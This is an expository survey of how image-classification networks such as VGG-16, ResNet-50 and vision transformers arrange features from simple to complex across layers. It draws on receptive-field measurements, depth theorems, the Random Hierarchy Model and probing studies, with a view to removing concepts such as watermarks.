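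Strides enlarge the area more dependably than extra layers do. Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, measured σ at the end of each of ResNet-50's four stages. Each stage is a group of blocks, and a stride of 2 halves the grid's width and height between stages. Across 5,000 photographs, σ grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next, close to the stride. Moving to the next stage therefore changes the area more than moving a few blocks within a stage.

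The gap between the full and effective fields is small in early layers and grows with depth. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* measured the effective field by sliding an 11×11 patch over the images that most activated each unit and recording where it changed the response. In the network trained on ImageNet, the measured field was 18 pixels wide out of a possible 19 after the first pooling layer, 51 out of 99 at the third convolution, and 70 out of 195 after the last pooling layer.

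So the widths in the VGG-16 table are upper bounds, and a feature that just fits into one layer's window may appear only in a later layer. The effective field describes average influence, so a unit can still respond to a strong signal near the edge of its full field. Only pixels outside the full field have no effect. For ResNet-50, a σ of about 64 pixels in a 224-pixel image means that units in late layers draw on most of the picture, though unevenly.

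### Networks that combine distant pixels early

One way to weaken the limit on area is to use much larger filters. A single layer with a 31×31 filter covers as much of its input as fifteen stacked 3×3 layers. Ding and colleagues built a convolutional network, RepLKNet, with filters of up to 31×31. In RepLKNet, the central area containing half of the total influence covered 43.2% of the enlarged images, compared with 3.2% in ResNet-101. *UniConvNet* (2025) also aims to enlarge the effective field and cites work with filters larger than 51×51.

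The larger area may also affect which features a network uses. In tests where shape and texture conflicted, RepLKNet relied on shape more than ResNet-152 did, while a version of RepLKNet with 3×3 filters behaved much like ResNet-152. This suggests that part of the preference for texture comes from the small effective field, though Burgert and colleagues' objections to such tests apply here too.

Attention layers, the main component of vision transformers, can remove the limit entirely. An attention layer computes the output at each position as a weighted average over other positions, with weights that depend on the image. If the average covers the whole image, even the first layer can combine information from opposite corners. Some transformers restrict attention to smaller windows, which partly restores the limit.

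Global pooling inside the network has a similar effect. A squeeze-and-excitation block, for example, averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to rescale the channels. Every later unit then depends on every pixel, although only through those averages. ResNet-50 has no such blocks, but its penultimate layer covers the whole image because of the final averaging step.

A network that has access to distant inputs may not learn to use them. *Revisiting Neural Processes via Fourier Transform and Volterra Series* (2026) describes a model that connects every input to every other but, after training, relies mostly on nearby ones. That model predicts functions from a few known points rather than classifying images, so it only illustrates the possibility.

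### What one nonlinear step cannot compute

Even with an unlimited field of view, a first layer could not compute every feature, because it applies only one weighted sum and one ReLU. Let x be 1 if there is an edge in the left half of a window and 0 otherwise, and let y be the same for the right half. Suppose we want a unit that responds when exactly one half contains an edge (a function called exclusive-or), for instance to mark where a striped area ends.

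A single filter followed by a ReLU outputs ReLU(ux + vy + b), where u and v are weights and b is a constant called the bias. To compute exclusive-or, it would have to meet four conditions:

- With no edge, the output is zero, so b ≤ 0.
- With an edge only on the left, it is positive, so u + b > 0.
- With an edge only on the right, it is positive, so v + b > 0.
- With both edges, it is zero, so u + v + b ≤ 0.

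Adding the second and third conditions gives u + v + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, u + v + b is at least u + v + 2b, so it is also positive. This contradicts the fourth condition, so no choice of weights satisfies all four conditions.

Two layers are enough. The first computes p = ReLU(x + y) and q = ReLU(x + y − 1), and the second computes ReLU(p − 2q):

| x | y | p | q | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
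| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The unit q detects when both edges are present, and the second layer uses its output to cancel the response. Hadji and Wildes recount that the perceptron, an early neural network, could not model this function, called exclusive-or, and that this finding held back research until people generalised the perceptron to many layers.

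The same problem arises with real pixels. Suppose we want a first-layer unit to respond to a vertical edge whichever side is darker, but not to a plain grey patch. If we measure brightness relative to that grey, swapping dark and light reverses the sign of the filter's weighted sum. The unit can respond to both versions only if its bias is positive, but then it also responds to plain grey. A second layer can solve this by adding the outputs of two opposite filters, as InceptionV1's second layer does.

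Simonyan and Zisserman tested whether extra steps help when the area covered stays the same. They took a network with ten 3×3 convolutional layers and replaced each pair with a single 5×5 layer, which covers the same patch but applies one ReLU instead of two. The network with 5×5 layers had a 7% higher error on ImageNet. This is only one comparison, and it measures accuracy, not which features each layer contains.

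Beyond the first layer, the limit on steps is less strict than the limit on area. A unit cannot respond to a pixel outside its receptive field, however many channels are added. But extra channels can partly make up for missing steps, because a wide layer can compute many intermediate results at once. Theorems on depth describe how many channels this takes. With a fixed number of channels, such as the 64 in each of VGG-16's first two layers, early layers in practice cannot compute a feature that requires many steps.

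### Late layers can still hold simple features

The two limits on early layers don't prevent late layers from encoding simple features. A late layer has access to a large area and many steps, but it doesn't have to use them. In VGG-16, a 3×3 filter can copy a channel exactly if its central weight for that channel is 1 and all its other weights are 0. The ReLU leaves the copy unchanged, because the previous ReLU has already removed any negative numbers. Max pooling blurs the position of a response but keeps the strongest value in each window, so the output of a red detector in the first group of layers could be copied through to the last group and still indicate red. In ResNet-50, the residual connections make copying even easier. How much trained networks do this has to be measured, but VGG-16's last convolutional layer contains colour detectors, which shows that simple features can survive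 that far.

This supports only half of the simple rule for removing a concept. If recognising a concept takes a large area of the image or many steps, no unit before a certain layer can represent it. In those earlier layers, an engineer can only suppress the simpler features that make it up, which other concepts probably share. At conv2_2 in VGG-16, for example, a unit could respond to fragments of the strokes in the "carton" watermark but not to a line of characters. A simple concept, however, can appear in the first layer and need not disappear in any later one.

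## Why does training build complex features out of simple ones?

The limits on early layers explain why complex features cannot appear near the input, but not why later layers learn them. Those layers could go unused or detect only more colours and textures. Theorists have two explanations for why a trained network combines simple features into complex ones instead. Building a complicated function in steps can take far fewer units than computing it all at once. And if the data have a layered structure, a deep network can learn that structure from far fewer examples than a shallow one. The second explanation is closer to what happens in training, but it assumes that images have such a structure, which is hard to test.

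### What extra layers save

Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, studied a function that a small network can compute by repeating one operation:

h(z) = ReLU(2 × ReLU(z) − 4 × ReLU(z − ½))

As z goes from 0 to 1, h rises in a straight line to 1 at the midpoint and falls back to 0, which makes one triangular peak. Applying h to its own output gives two peaks, because the outer h makes one peak as the inner h rises from 0 to 1 and another as it falls back to 0. Each further application doubles the number of peaks. Each application takes two layers and three units, so ten applications produce 512 peaks with 20 layers and 30 units.

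A hidden layer is a layer of units between the input and the final weighted sum. A network with only one hidden layer outputs a weighted sum of ReLUs, and each ReLU adds at most one bend to the graph. A zigzag with 512 peaks has 1,023 bends between 0 and 1, so this network needs at least 1,023 units to produce it.

Telgarsky's proof generalises this count. It bounds how often a network's output can cross the halfway line, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers but only polynomially with the number of units. A network with too few crossings stays on one side of the line while the zigzag crosses it many times, so it is on the wrong side about half the time. For every whole number k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, while every network with at most k layers and 2^k units has an average error of at least 1/64.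 For k = 20, the deep network has 16,008 layers and 24,012 units, and the shallower networks that can't match it have up to 20 layers and about a million units.

Networks that classify photographs have far fewer than 16,000 layers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version with a smaller gap, in which the deep network has on the order of L² layers and the shallow one has L. Results about small, fixed numbers of layers are more relevant to a network like VGG-16. According to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026), Eldan and Shamir found functions that two hidden layers can express with a moderate number of units, while one hidden layer needs a number that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For a decade, nobody could prove the same when the shallower network had more than one hidden layer. Safran (2026) proved it for every fixed depth in *Every Layer Counts*,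 showing that at each depth there are functions that need exponentially fewer units if the network has one more layer. However, the proof uses inputs that are exponentially far from zero or, equivalently, functions that change exponentially fast. Pixel values lie in a fixed range, and nothing suggests that recognising a dog requires such a steep function.

Extra layers reduce the number of units a network needs, but beyond two hidden layers they do not enlarge the set of functions it can compute. Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2026), in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need*, proved that two hidden layers can exactly reproduce a ReLU network of any depth. Their proof reduces the problem to finding the largest of n numbers. A deep network can do this by comparing the numbers in pairs and passing the larger of each pair to the next round, which takes nine comparisons in four rounds for ten numbers.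 One of the two-layer constructions instead adds up n! × 2^(n−2) terms, or about 929 million for ten numbers, plus some corrections, though a smaller construction may exist. The theorem also assumes that every unit can take input from the whole image, so receptive fields still limit what early convolutional layers can compute.

### Functions made of small pieces

A zigzag has little in common with a photograph. Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep -- but Not Shallow -- Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, considered functions that look more like the textbook account of vision, in which small local functions feed into one another. With eight inputs, such a function could be

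f = g₇( g₅(g₁(x₁, x₂), g₂(x₃, x₄)), g₆(g₃(x₅, x₆), g₄(x₇, x₈)) )

Each g takes only two inputs, much as a unit might combine two neighbouring edges into a corner. Let n be the number of inputs, ε the error we are willing to accept, and m a measure of smoothness (the number of times each function can be differentiated). Ignoring constant factors, the number of units needed is

- ε^(−n/m) for a shallow network
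- (n − 1) × ε^(−2/m) for a deep network with the same tree shape as the function

With eight inputs, an error of 0.1 and m = 1, the shallow network needs about 100 million units and the deep one about 700.

A grid illustrates the idea of the proof. To approximate a function of two inputs, we can divide each input's range into ten intervals and store one value for each of the 100 cells. With eight inputs, the grid has 10⁸ cells. The deep network instead approximates each of the seven small functions separately, using about 100 units for each. Errors in g₁ pass up to g₅ and g₇, but a smooth function magnifies a small error only by a limited factor, so the total error stays proportional to ε. The deep network's exponent therefore depends on the number of inputs to each small function, which is two, and not on the size of the image.

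The figure for shallow networks is a worst case over all functions of n inputs, and some functions may need a much smaller network. The figure for deep networks applies only if the function has this structure and the network's connections match it.

### Learning a hierarchy from examples

Even if an efficient network exists, training may not find it. Training uses gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to reduce the error on the training examples. In *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023) studied what gradient descent learns from artificial data whose structure they knew exactly, generated by a procedure they call the Random Hierarchy Model.

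The recipe works from the top down. A class produces a short list of high-level features, each of these produces a short list of lower-level features, and so on for L levels. The features at the bottom play the role of the image. Every class and every feature has m alternative lists, called synonyms, and the recipe picks one at random each time. A miniature version could have two classes, two levels and two synonyms:

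- A cat is PQ or RP, and a dog is PR or QQ.
- P is 12 or 31, Q is 11 or 23, and R is 33 or 21.

To generate a cat, we might pick PQ, then 12 for P and 23 for Q, which gives 1223. Picking the other synonyms for P and Q gives 3111. Both are cats of the form PQ, but they differ in every position, so comparing them digit by digit would not help.

A network could memorise the eight possible cats and eight possible dogs, but memorising becomes impractical as the hierarchy grows. With eight classes, eight features at each level, eight synonyms and three levels of pairs, there are 16.8 million possible examples. A better strategy is to learn that the pairs 12 and 31 mean the same thing. The network can then replace each pair with a single symbol, halving the input's length, and repeat this until only the class is left.

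Training gives the network only the class of each example, so it has to learn the synonyms indirectly. It can do this because synonyms occur as often as each other within any given class. The table gives the frequencies for the first pair of digits in the miniature version.

| First pair | High-level feature | Share of examples that are cats |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or 31 | P | 50% |
| 11 or 23 | Q | 0% |
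| 33 or 21 | R | 100% |

Cagnetta and colleagues show that gradient descent uses these frequencies. In a simplified network with one hidden layer that takes a single pair as input, the first training step changes the weights for each pair according to how often that pair occurs with each class. With enough data, the change is the same for synonyms, and the hidden layer responds to them in the same way.

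"Enough data" has a definite meaning here. Write n_c for the number of classes, v for the number of features at each level and P for the number of training examples. The lowest level has mv different pairs. Within one class, m^L sequences of choices lead to the pair at a given position, so each pair gets m^L/(mv) of them on average. Because the rules are random, the actual number varies around this average, and that variation is the signal that tells pairs apart. The noise comes from having only about P/(n_c mv) training examples for each combination of class and pair. Relative to the averages, the two are

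signal ≈ 1 / √(m^L / (mv))

noise ≈ 1 / √(P / (n_c mv))

They are equal when P = n_c × m^L. In the version with 16.8 million possible examples, this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096.

Cagnetta and colleagues trained convolutional networks with L + 1 layers on many versions of the task and recorded how many examples each network needed to bring its error below a tenth of the error from guessing. This number closely followed the formula n_c × m^L as they varied the number of classes, synonyms and levels, and it did not depend on v. Networks with a single hidden layer needed a number of examples proportional to the total number possible, but the researchers tested them only on two levels of pairs, with v classes and v synonyms. In that case, the total is v⁴ and the formula for deep networks gives v³, so the gap is at most about a factor of v. The huge advantage of deep networks at three or more levels therefore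 relies on extrapolating the results for shallow networks, although *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (2024), which builds on the model, also describes shallow networks' need for data as exponential in the length of the input.

The researchers also checked whether the deep networks really grouped synonyms. They swapped the pairs in an example for synonyms and measured how much each layer's activations changed:

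sensitivity = (average squared change after a swap) / (average squared difference between two random examples)

A value near 1 means that a swap changes the layer's output as much as using a different example would, and 0 means that the swap doesn't change it. In a four-layer network trained on data with three levels, the first layer stayed sensitive, since a single weighted sum cannot in general give synonyms the same output. The second and later layers became insensitive to swaps of the lowest-level synonyms, and the third and later layers also became insensitive to swaps of synonyms one level higher. Both changes appeared at roughly the number of training examples at which the error fell.

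This is the clearest demonstration that gradient descent can arrange features by complexity across layers without anyone specifying that arrangement. Gradient descent failed to do so in two cases. When the researchers trained deep networks in a way that kept the weights close to their random starting values, the networks learned no new features and needed exponentially many examples. Deep networks also did little better than guessing when the researchers changed the rules so that every low-level pair was equally common in all classes, even after training on over 90% of all possible examples. Depth therefore helps only if simple features carry some information about the class. By this reasoning, a watermark on many "carton" photographs should be particularly easy to learn, because it correlates directly with the class.

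In the model, once a layer gives 12 and 31 the same output, no later layer can recover which of them was in the input. A network that followed the model perfectly would therefore discard simple details on the way to the output. Real networks can keep some of these details, which matters for removing concepts. For example, the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 still contains colour detectors.

### How later layers improve earlier ones

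It would be natural to imagine that a network finishes its edge detectors, then builds textures from them, and then objects. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, argue that this one-way process gives poor early features. Their example is a network that has to learn the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

The early layers should learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, which the later layers can reuse to compute the squared term. But if we train the early layers alone, training also fits them to the squared term, which mixes some of x₃ into their features. When we train the later layers too, they fit the squared term, and the early features lose the unwanted x₃. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that a modified form of gradient descent can learn a class of layered functions efficiently in this way. The proof is for units that square their input instead of applying a ReLU, and it requires each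 layer of the target function to contribute much less than the one before.

They also tested the idea on a 34-layer residual network and CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. When they trained the first nine convolutional layers, froze them and then trained the rest, accuracy was 69.8%. Training all the layers together gave 79.3%. Freezing only the first layer and letting the other eight keep changing gave 79.9%, so accuracy had dropped because those eight were frozen too soon. The later training changed the early layers only slightly, and their weights with and without these changes had a correlation above 0.9. An early layer's features therefore depend partly on the layers after it, even though information in the finished network flows only forwards.

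### Are images hierarchical?

All of this theory assumes that the task has a layered structure. This is plausible for photographs, since a face contains eyes and an eye contains edges, but there is little direct evidence for it.

Cagnetta and colleagues make a rough numerical check with CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten classes. If images have three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms per feature, the formula gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 training examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is weak support for the formula because the range is so wide, and because nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in a photograph. The estimate is very sensitive to both numbers. With four levels and 15 synonyms, it rises to about 500,000 examples, ten times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set.

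Other evidence comes from looking inside trained networks. In the opinion paper *Deep Nets*, Yuille and Liu (2018) describe regular patterns of activity that roughly correspond to parts of vehicles, but they call such studies "fairly impressionistic". The account of InceptionV1's dog-head circuit is more detailed. Both accounts show that networks build some objects from parts, as we would expect if images were hierarchical, but they do not show that the task requires it.

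Accuracy figures suggest that a shallow hierarchy of features is enough for much of image classification. Allen-Zhu and Li report that a network with two hidden layers can classify over 75% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and that going from seven layers to eight adds less than one percentage point. They take this as support for their assumption that later layers contribute less and less. Perhaps the deeper levels matter only for a minority of difficult images. BagNet's success on ImageNet with 33-pixel squares also suggests that a shallow hierarchy is often enough, because BagNet never combines parts into a whole object.

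Photographs also do not fit the assumptions of the Random Hierarchy Model. In the model, each low-level pattern belongs to exactly one higher-level feature, but a dark disc in a photograph could be an eye, a button or a distant wheel. The model also has no noise, though Cagnetta and colleagues suggest adding it in future work. Its formula for the number of training examples needed therefore cannot be relied on for exact numbers with real images. The general point, that a network can find intermediate features by how they correlate with the class, does not depend on these details.

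### A check with vision transformers

In a convolutional network, small receptive fields would produce some progression from simple to complex whatever the training did. Vision transformers are a useful comparison because they do not have this limit. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, examined four of them, each with 12 blocks and 768 units per block. The four share an architecture but differ in their training:

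- The supervised ViT learned to classify labelled images.
- DINOv2 learned from 142 million images without labels.
- MAE learned to fill in hidden parts of images.
- CLIP learned to match images with captions.

To label the units automatically, the researchers showed each network 113,305 images and found the ones that activated each unit most. They then used CLIP to choose, from the 20,000 most common English words, the word that best fitted those images. In each layer, they kept only the units whose label fitted better than that layer's average, which left around 310 to 330 of the 768. The remaining units had 1,450 different labels, which the researchers sorted into categories with the help of chatbots. The table covers the six main categories.

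| Category | Words | Where the transformers had most of these units |
|---|---|---|
| Colours | 45 | First layer, with almost none in the last |
| Textures and materials | 74 | Early and middle layers |
| Objects and machines | 449 | Late layers |
| Natural elements and organisms | 254 | Late layers |
| Places and buildings | 270 | Fairly even, except for a peak in DINOv2's middle layers |
| Activities | 154 | Fairly even, except in DINOv2's middle layers and CLIP's late ones |

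Colours were the largest category in the first layer of all four networks. Only 3% of the words in the list are colour words, so the list's makeup does not explain this. Early layers had fewer than 100 different labels, about half as many as late layers, because many early units shared a label. For example, 19 units in the first layer of the supervised ViT were labelled "green". ResNet-50 showed the same overall progression, but had more texture units in its middle layers than the transformers did.

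The researchers also took the five images that most activated each unit and scored their complexity with a network trained on human ratings of 9,600 images. The average score rose steadily through the layers in every transformer except DINOv2, where it peaked in the middle layers, dipped, and rose again in the last. DINOv2's number of different labels fell slightly across the early layers and jumped in the last one, along with the share of object units. Layer depth would therefore be a less reliable guide to concept complexity in DINOv2, even though it starts with colours and ends with objects like the others.

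More than half of the units in each layer had no label that passed the threshold, and no everyday word describes a unit that responds to edges at one particular angle. In an earlier user study of the labelling method, people judged about 55% to 80% of its descriptions fitting. As with Network Dissection, a layer without colour labels may still encode colour.

Even so, the progression in four differently trained transformers is good evidence that small receptive fields are not its only cause. It does not distinguish between the two remaining explanations. The first block of a transformer still applies only a few nonlinear steps, which may be too few to compute complex features, as Dorszewski and colleagues suggest. Or training might favour building on simple features even when the network could compute complex ones in fewer steps.

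In a further experiment, the researchers trained three of the transformers further on a narrow task, either telling apart 200 species of birds or recognising eight types of blood cell under a microscope. The number of different concepts in the late layers generally fell. On the blood cells, where colour and shape matter most, the share of colour and texture units grew, while the shares for objects, organisms and activities shrank. The architecture stayed the same, so the new task must have caused the change. Late layers in these networks hold complex concepts to the extent that the training task makes them useful.

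## Do late layers hold only complex features?

Late layers hold simple features too. Network Dissection found colour detectors in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, although it could only find concepts on its list of labels. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) used no such list. It extracted 10,000 features from the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 and scored each one by how early in the network a linear probe could decode it.

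### Scoring complexity

The last block of ResNet-50 outputs 2,048 channels on a 7×7 grid. Fel and colleagues searched for 10,000 directions that reproduce these activations when added together in the right amounts. Each direction is a feature, and its value for an image is the amount of that direction in the image's activations. When they replaced the activations with the weighted sums of these directions, over 99% of the predictions stayed the same, so the directions capture nearly everything the classifier uses.

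The score is based on V-information, which measures only what a reader with limited methods can extract. V is the set of methods the reader may use. For a person, Alain and Bengio's photograph of a lion holds more V-information about the animal than the same file in hexadecimal.

Here the reader is a linear probe. Let z be the value of a feature, and let I be the V-information about z in one layer's activations. If the probe's errors follow a bell curve of fixed width, then

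I = Var(z) × R²

Var(z) is the feature's variance, the average squared error from guessing its mean for every image. R² is the fraction of that error that the best linear probe removes. If guessing the mean gives an error of 1 and the probe's error is 0.1, R² and I are both 0.9. The variance is typically about 1, so I usually lies between 0 and 1.

The complexity score K is 1 minus the average of I over the network's n layers:

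K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ) / n

The table works this out for two invented features in a network with four layers.

| Feature | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Average | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.925 | 0.075 |
| Whiskers | 0 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

A low score means a simple feature. (One sentence in the paper describes the scale the other way round, but the formula and the results agree with the table.)

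A feature counts as complex under K if it becomes readable late, so the study cannot be evidence that complex features appear late. It can show which features those are, and how the network learns and uses them. K is also an average over layers, so it doesn't show the layer at which a feature appears. The values 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6 and the values 0, 0, 1, 1 both give K = 0.5, but a probe can partly read the first feature at every layer and cannot read the second at all before layer 3.

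### Which features are simple?

Inspecting 10,000 features one by one is impractical, so Fel and colleagues sorted them into 150 groups of similar directions. They picked 30 groups from across the range of scores and named them using synthetic images that strongly activate each group.

- The simple groups included sky, sea, grass, lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks.
- The groups of medium complexity included signs of low image quality, trademarks and various human features, although ImageNet has no class for people.
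- The complex groups included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers.

The low score for watermarks suggests that a linear probe can detect writing from fairly early layers, even though a line of Chinese characters, as in the "carton" example, looks intricate to a person. However, the study did not test Chinese watermarks separately, and detecting writing is easier than reading it.

Whiskers were among the most complex groups even though they are concrete and cover little of the image, so K must measure something other than size or abstraction. The high score for curves is odd, since InceptionV1 has curve detectors in its early layers. Perhaps the curve features in ResNet-50's penultimate layer respond to longer or more specific curves, but Fel and colleagues did not compare them with InceptionV1's detectors.

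### How simple features reach the last layer

Fel and colleagues examined the 100 simplest and the 100 most complex features at every block of ResNet-50, separating x, the input that the residual connection carries forward, from F(x), the block's own output. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is high when images that are similar in one set of numbers are also similar in the other.

For the simple features, the match between x and the final feature was nearly at its best after about block 3 of 16, and the later blocks mostly passed these features along. For the complex features, the match improved gradually in both x and F(x), so many blocks helped build them.

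The researchers repeated the analysis on another copy of ResNet-50 with newly extracted features, using V-information instead of CKA, and found the same overall pattern. F(x) held a lot of information about the simple features in the early blocks and less in later blocks, as the residual connections carried it instead.

Fel and colleagues measured similarity but did not cut any connections to see which features disappeared. Simple features can also survive without residual connections, as the colour detectors in VGG-16 do.

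### Simple features come first and matter more

Fel and colleagues trained their network for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. They probed the penultimate layer after every epoch to find out when each final feature became available. Complex features tended to become readable later in training. The correlation between complexity and lateness was nearly 0.5, which is a clear tendency with many exceptions.

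They also measured each feature's importance, meaning how much it contributes to the class scores. Because the classifier is linear, they could calculate this by multiplying the feature's value by its weight for the class, taking the absolute value, and averaging over images. After the first epoch, importance had no clear relation to complexity. By the end of training, the most important features were mostly simple.

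The complex features still mattered as a group. When Fel and colleagues removed them step by step, starting with the most complex, accuracy fell noticeably. They call these "support features", and each does little alone.

Simple features were also more redundant. When the researchers hid 10%, 50% or 90% of the units in the penultimate layer, the remaining units' match to simple features fell less than their match to complex ones. Switching off a few units is therefore less likely to remove a simple artefact than a complex one.

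Over the course of training, the average complexity of the top 1% of features by importance fell, while the average over all features rose quickly and then levelled off. Fel and colleagues compare this to sedimentation, with important features settling into earlier layers. However, they extracted new features at each epoch, so the top 1% were not always the same features. The network may have made its important features readable in earlier layers, or come to rely on different, simpler ones.

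### Does this hold for other networks?

Fel and colleagues studied one architecture with one training schedule. Their score, K, also relies on the assumption that each layer makes every feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. If a layer stores a feature in a nonlinear form that later layers can use, K overestimates the feature's complexity. They say this assumption is clearly violated early in training, which weakens the sedimentation result in particular.

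All 10,000 features came from the penultimate layer, so they could not include simple features that the network had discarded earlier. The study therefore shows that some simple features reach the penultimate layer, but not what fraction do.

Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) ran the closest later test in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained a small vision transformer with 12 blocks on ImageNet, fitted sparse autoencoders to many combinations of layer and epoch, and tracked individual features by checking which images activated them. At most 4% of features moved towards later layers from any starting layer and epoch. Movement towards earlier layers was more common, especially early in training, and averaged about 2.5 layers where it was strongest.

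Järve and colleagues consider this consistent with the results for ResNet-50. Their study fills one gap by tracking the same features over time. But they did not measure importance, so they cannot say whether important features move more than others. They found no link between the type of feature and its movement. They also saw more specialised features later in training, with a single class dominating 8% of the features they took from the first epoch and 33% of those from the last. This loosely agrees with the finding that complex features come later.

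### Simple features can fade

A simple feature can become weaker in later layers if the task does not need it. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with artificial images in which shape, texture and colour varied independently. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to recognise one of the three and then probed the upper layers for the other two. Probes for the irrelevant features were less accurate than in an untrained network but still better than chance, so training had suppressed those features without erasing them.

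When colour and shape predicted the label equally well, however, AlexNet kept colour almost perfectly readable and partly suppressed shape. An artefact like the "carton" watermark also predicts the class, so a network may preserve it if it is easy to detect.

In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) sorted 900 photographs into groups with similar edges, colours or textures and looked at which photographs each layer placed close together. In the early layers of four large networks, over 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a group with it, compared with 15% for a random arrangement. In the late layers, this share fell considerably in ConvNeXt and a supervised vision transformer, both trained to classify images, but stayed high in DINOv2 and in iGPT, a transformer trained to predict the next pixel.

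A feature can account for very little of a layer's variance and still be fully available to the classifier. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a small network trained to answer an easy and a hard question about the same input. It answered both perfectly on new examples, yet the answer to the easy question accounted for over 50% of the variance in its penultimate layer and the answer to the hard one for only about 5%. Mahaut and Baroni conclude that classifiers discard simple features in their final layers, but their measure cannot establish this because it uses nearest neighbours, which depend on whatever varies most in a layer.

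The same example suggests that the 10,000 features studied in ResNet-50 may include too few complex ones, because directions chosen to reproduce the activations will favour features with a large variance.

In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured the loss of information more directly. For each convolutional layer in nine ImageNet networks, they took the patch of activations that a filter reads and tried to reconstruct it from the layer's output at that position. In VGG-16, ResNet-50 and five others, a linear decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer but only 10% to 40% at the last layer with filters larger than 1×1.

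Only some features survive a late convolution, largely because its output at each position is smaller than its input. A late 3×3 layer in VGG-16 takes in 3 × 3 × 512 = 4,608 numbers at each position and outputs 512. These figures exaggerate the loss, because neighbouring patches overlap and the output at the next position may preserve what this one drops. In ResNet-50, residual connections also carry information past the convolutions.

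### Blocks that refine instead of building

The textbook account implies that each layer builds more complex features than the one before. In residual networks, many blocks seem to make small corrections to existing features instead. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, give a mathematical reason. Let h be the activations entering a block and L(h) the loss, meaning the error that training tries to reduce. If the block's output F(h) is small, then

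L(h + F(h)) ≈ L(h) + F(h) · ∇L(h)

The gradient ∇L(h) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Training lowers the loss by making the last term negative, so it encourages each block to move the activations a small step towards a better answer. In four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, the term was negative on average for every block, and the steps were generally more closely aligned with the negative gradient in late blocks.

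The researchers then removed single blocks from the trained networks. In two of the networks, removing the first block ruined accuracy, while removing most of the later ones had little effect. The first blocks also changed the activations most, in some cases adding an output up to twice as large as the input. The other two networks had extra convolutions on the residual path between stages, and no single block was as critical. Jastrzębski and colleagues infer that those convolutions create most of the new features and the blocks refine them.

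In one test, a network's late blocks refined its predictions by settling close decisions. Many images that the network narrowly misclassified after one late block were classified correctly after the next, while overall accuracy barely changed.

ResNet-50 also has extra convolutions on the path between its four stages, so its blocks may behave similarly, though these experiments used small images and different networks. If ResNet-50's blocks do behave this way, a block's number is a poor guide to how complex its features are. Two neighbouring blocks in one stage probably hold similar features, so an engineer would learn more by comparing layers from different stages.

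### The tunnel effect

Some networks stop building features well before the output. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the class, and looked for the first layer whose probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy. They call the layers after it the tunnel.

| Network | Layers | Training images | First layer to reach 95% |
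|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | CIFAR-10 | 4 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-10 | 7 |
| VGG-19 | 19 | CIFAR-100 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-10 | 20 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | CIFAR-100 | 29 |

The tunnel mostly compresses the activations. In VGG-19, the activations for images of the same class moved closer together, and the classes moved further apart. The number of directions in which the activations varied noticeably fell to about ten, the number of classes in CIFAR-10. Details that did not help separate those classes became harder to read from the activations. When the researchers probed for ten CIFAR-100 classes that the network had never seen, accuracy was usually best just before the tunnel and fell inside it.

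The tunnel is not idle, however. Resetting its weights to their values before training substantially reduced accuracy, even though those weights had changed little.

All these networks learned from 32×32-pixel images. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, found that the effect depends heavily on the training data. When they trained the same 17-layer variant of VGG on the same photographs at two sizes, the tunnel began at layer 9 with 32×32 pixels and at layer 13 with 224×224. Training on more classes and randomly cropping and flipping the images also weakened the effect. Of eight widely used networks trained on ImageNet, most had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had a weak one.

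*Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026) proposes finding the split during training, removing the layers after it, and continuing to train the smaller network.

Compression could make an artefact hard to isolate. If a layer has only about as many directions as there are classes, a watermark has little room for its own direction and may become entangled with the one for "carton". None of these studies tested this with an artefact. Going by their results, the risk should be greater in a network trained on a few classes, such as two diagnoses, than in one trained on all of ImageNet.

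### Complexity sets the earliest useful layer

In the four-layer example, an engineer could look for the direction of "green" at any layer, but would find little sign of "whiskers" before layer 4. The complexity of a concept therefore limits how early the engineer can remove it. A simple concept can often be removed at any later layer too, because it is still present there.

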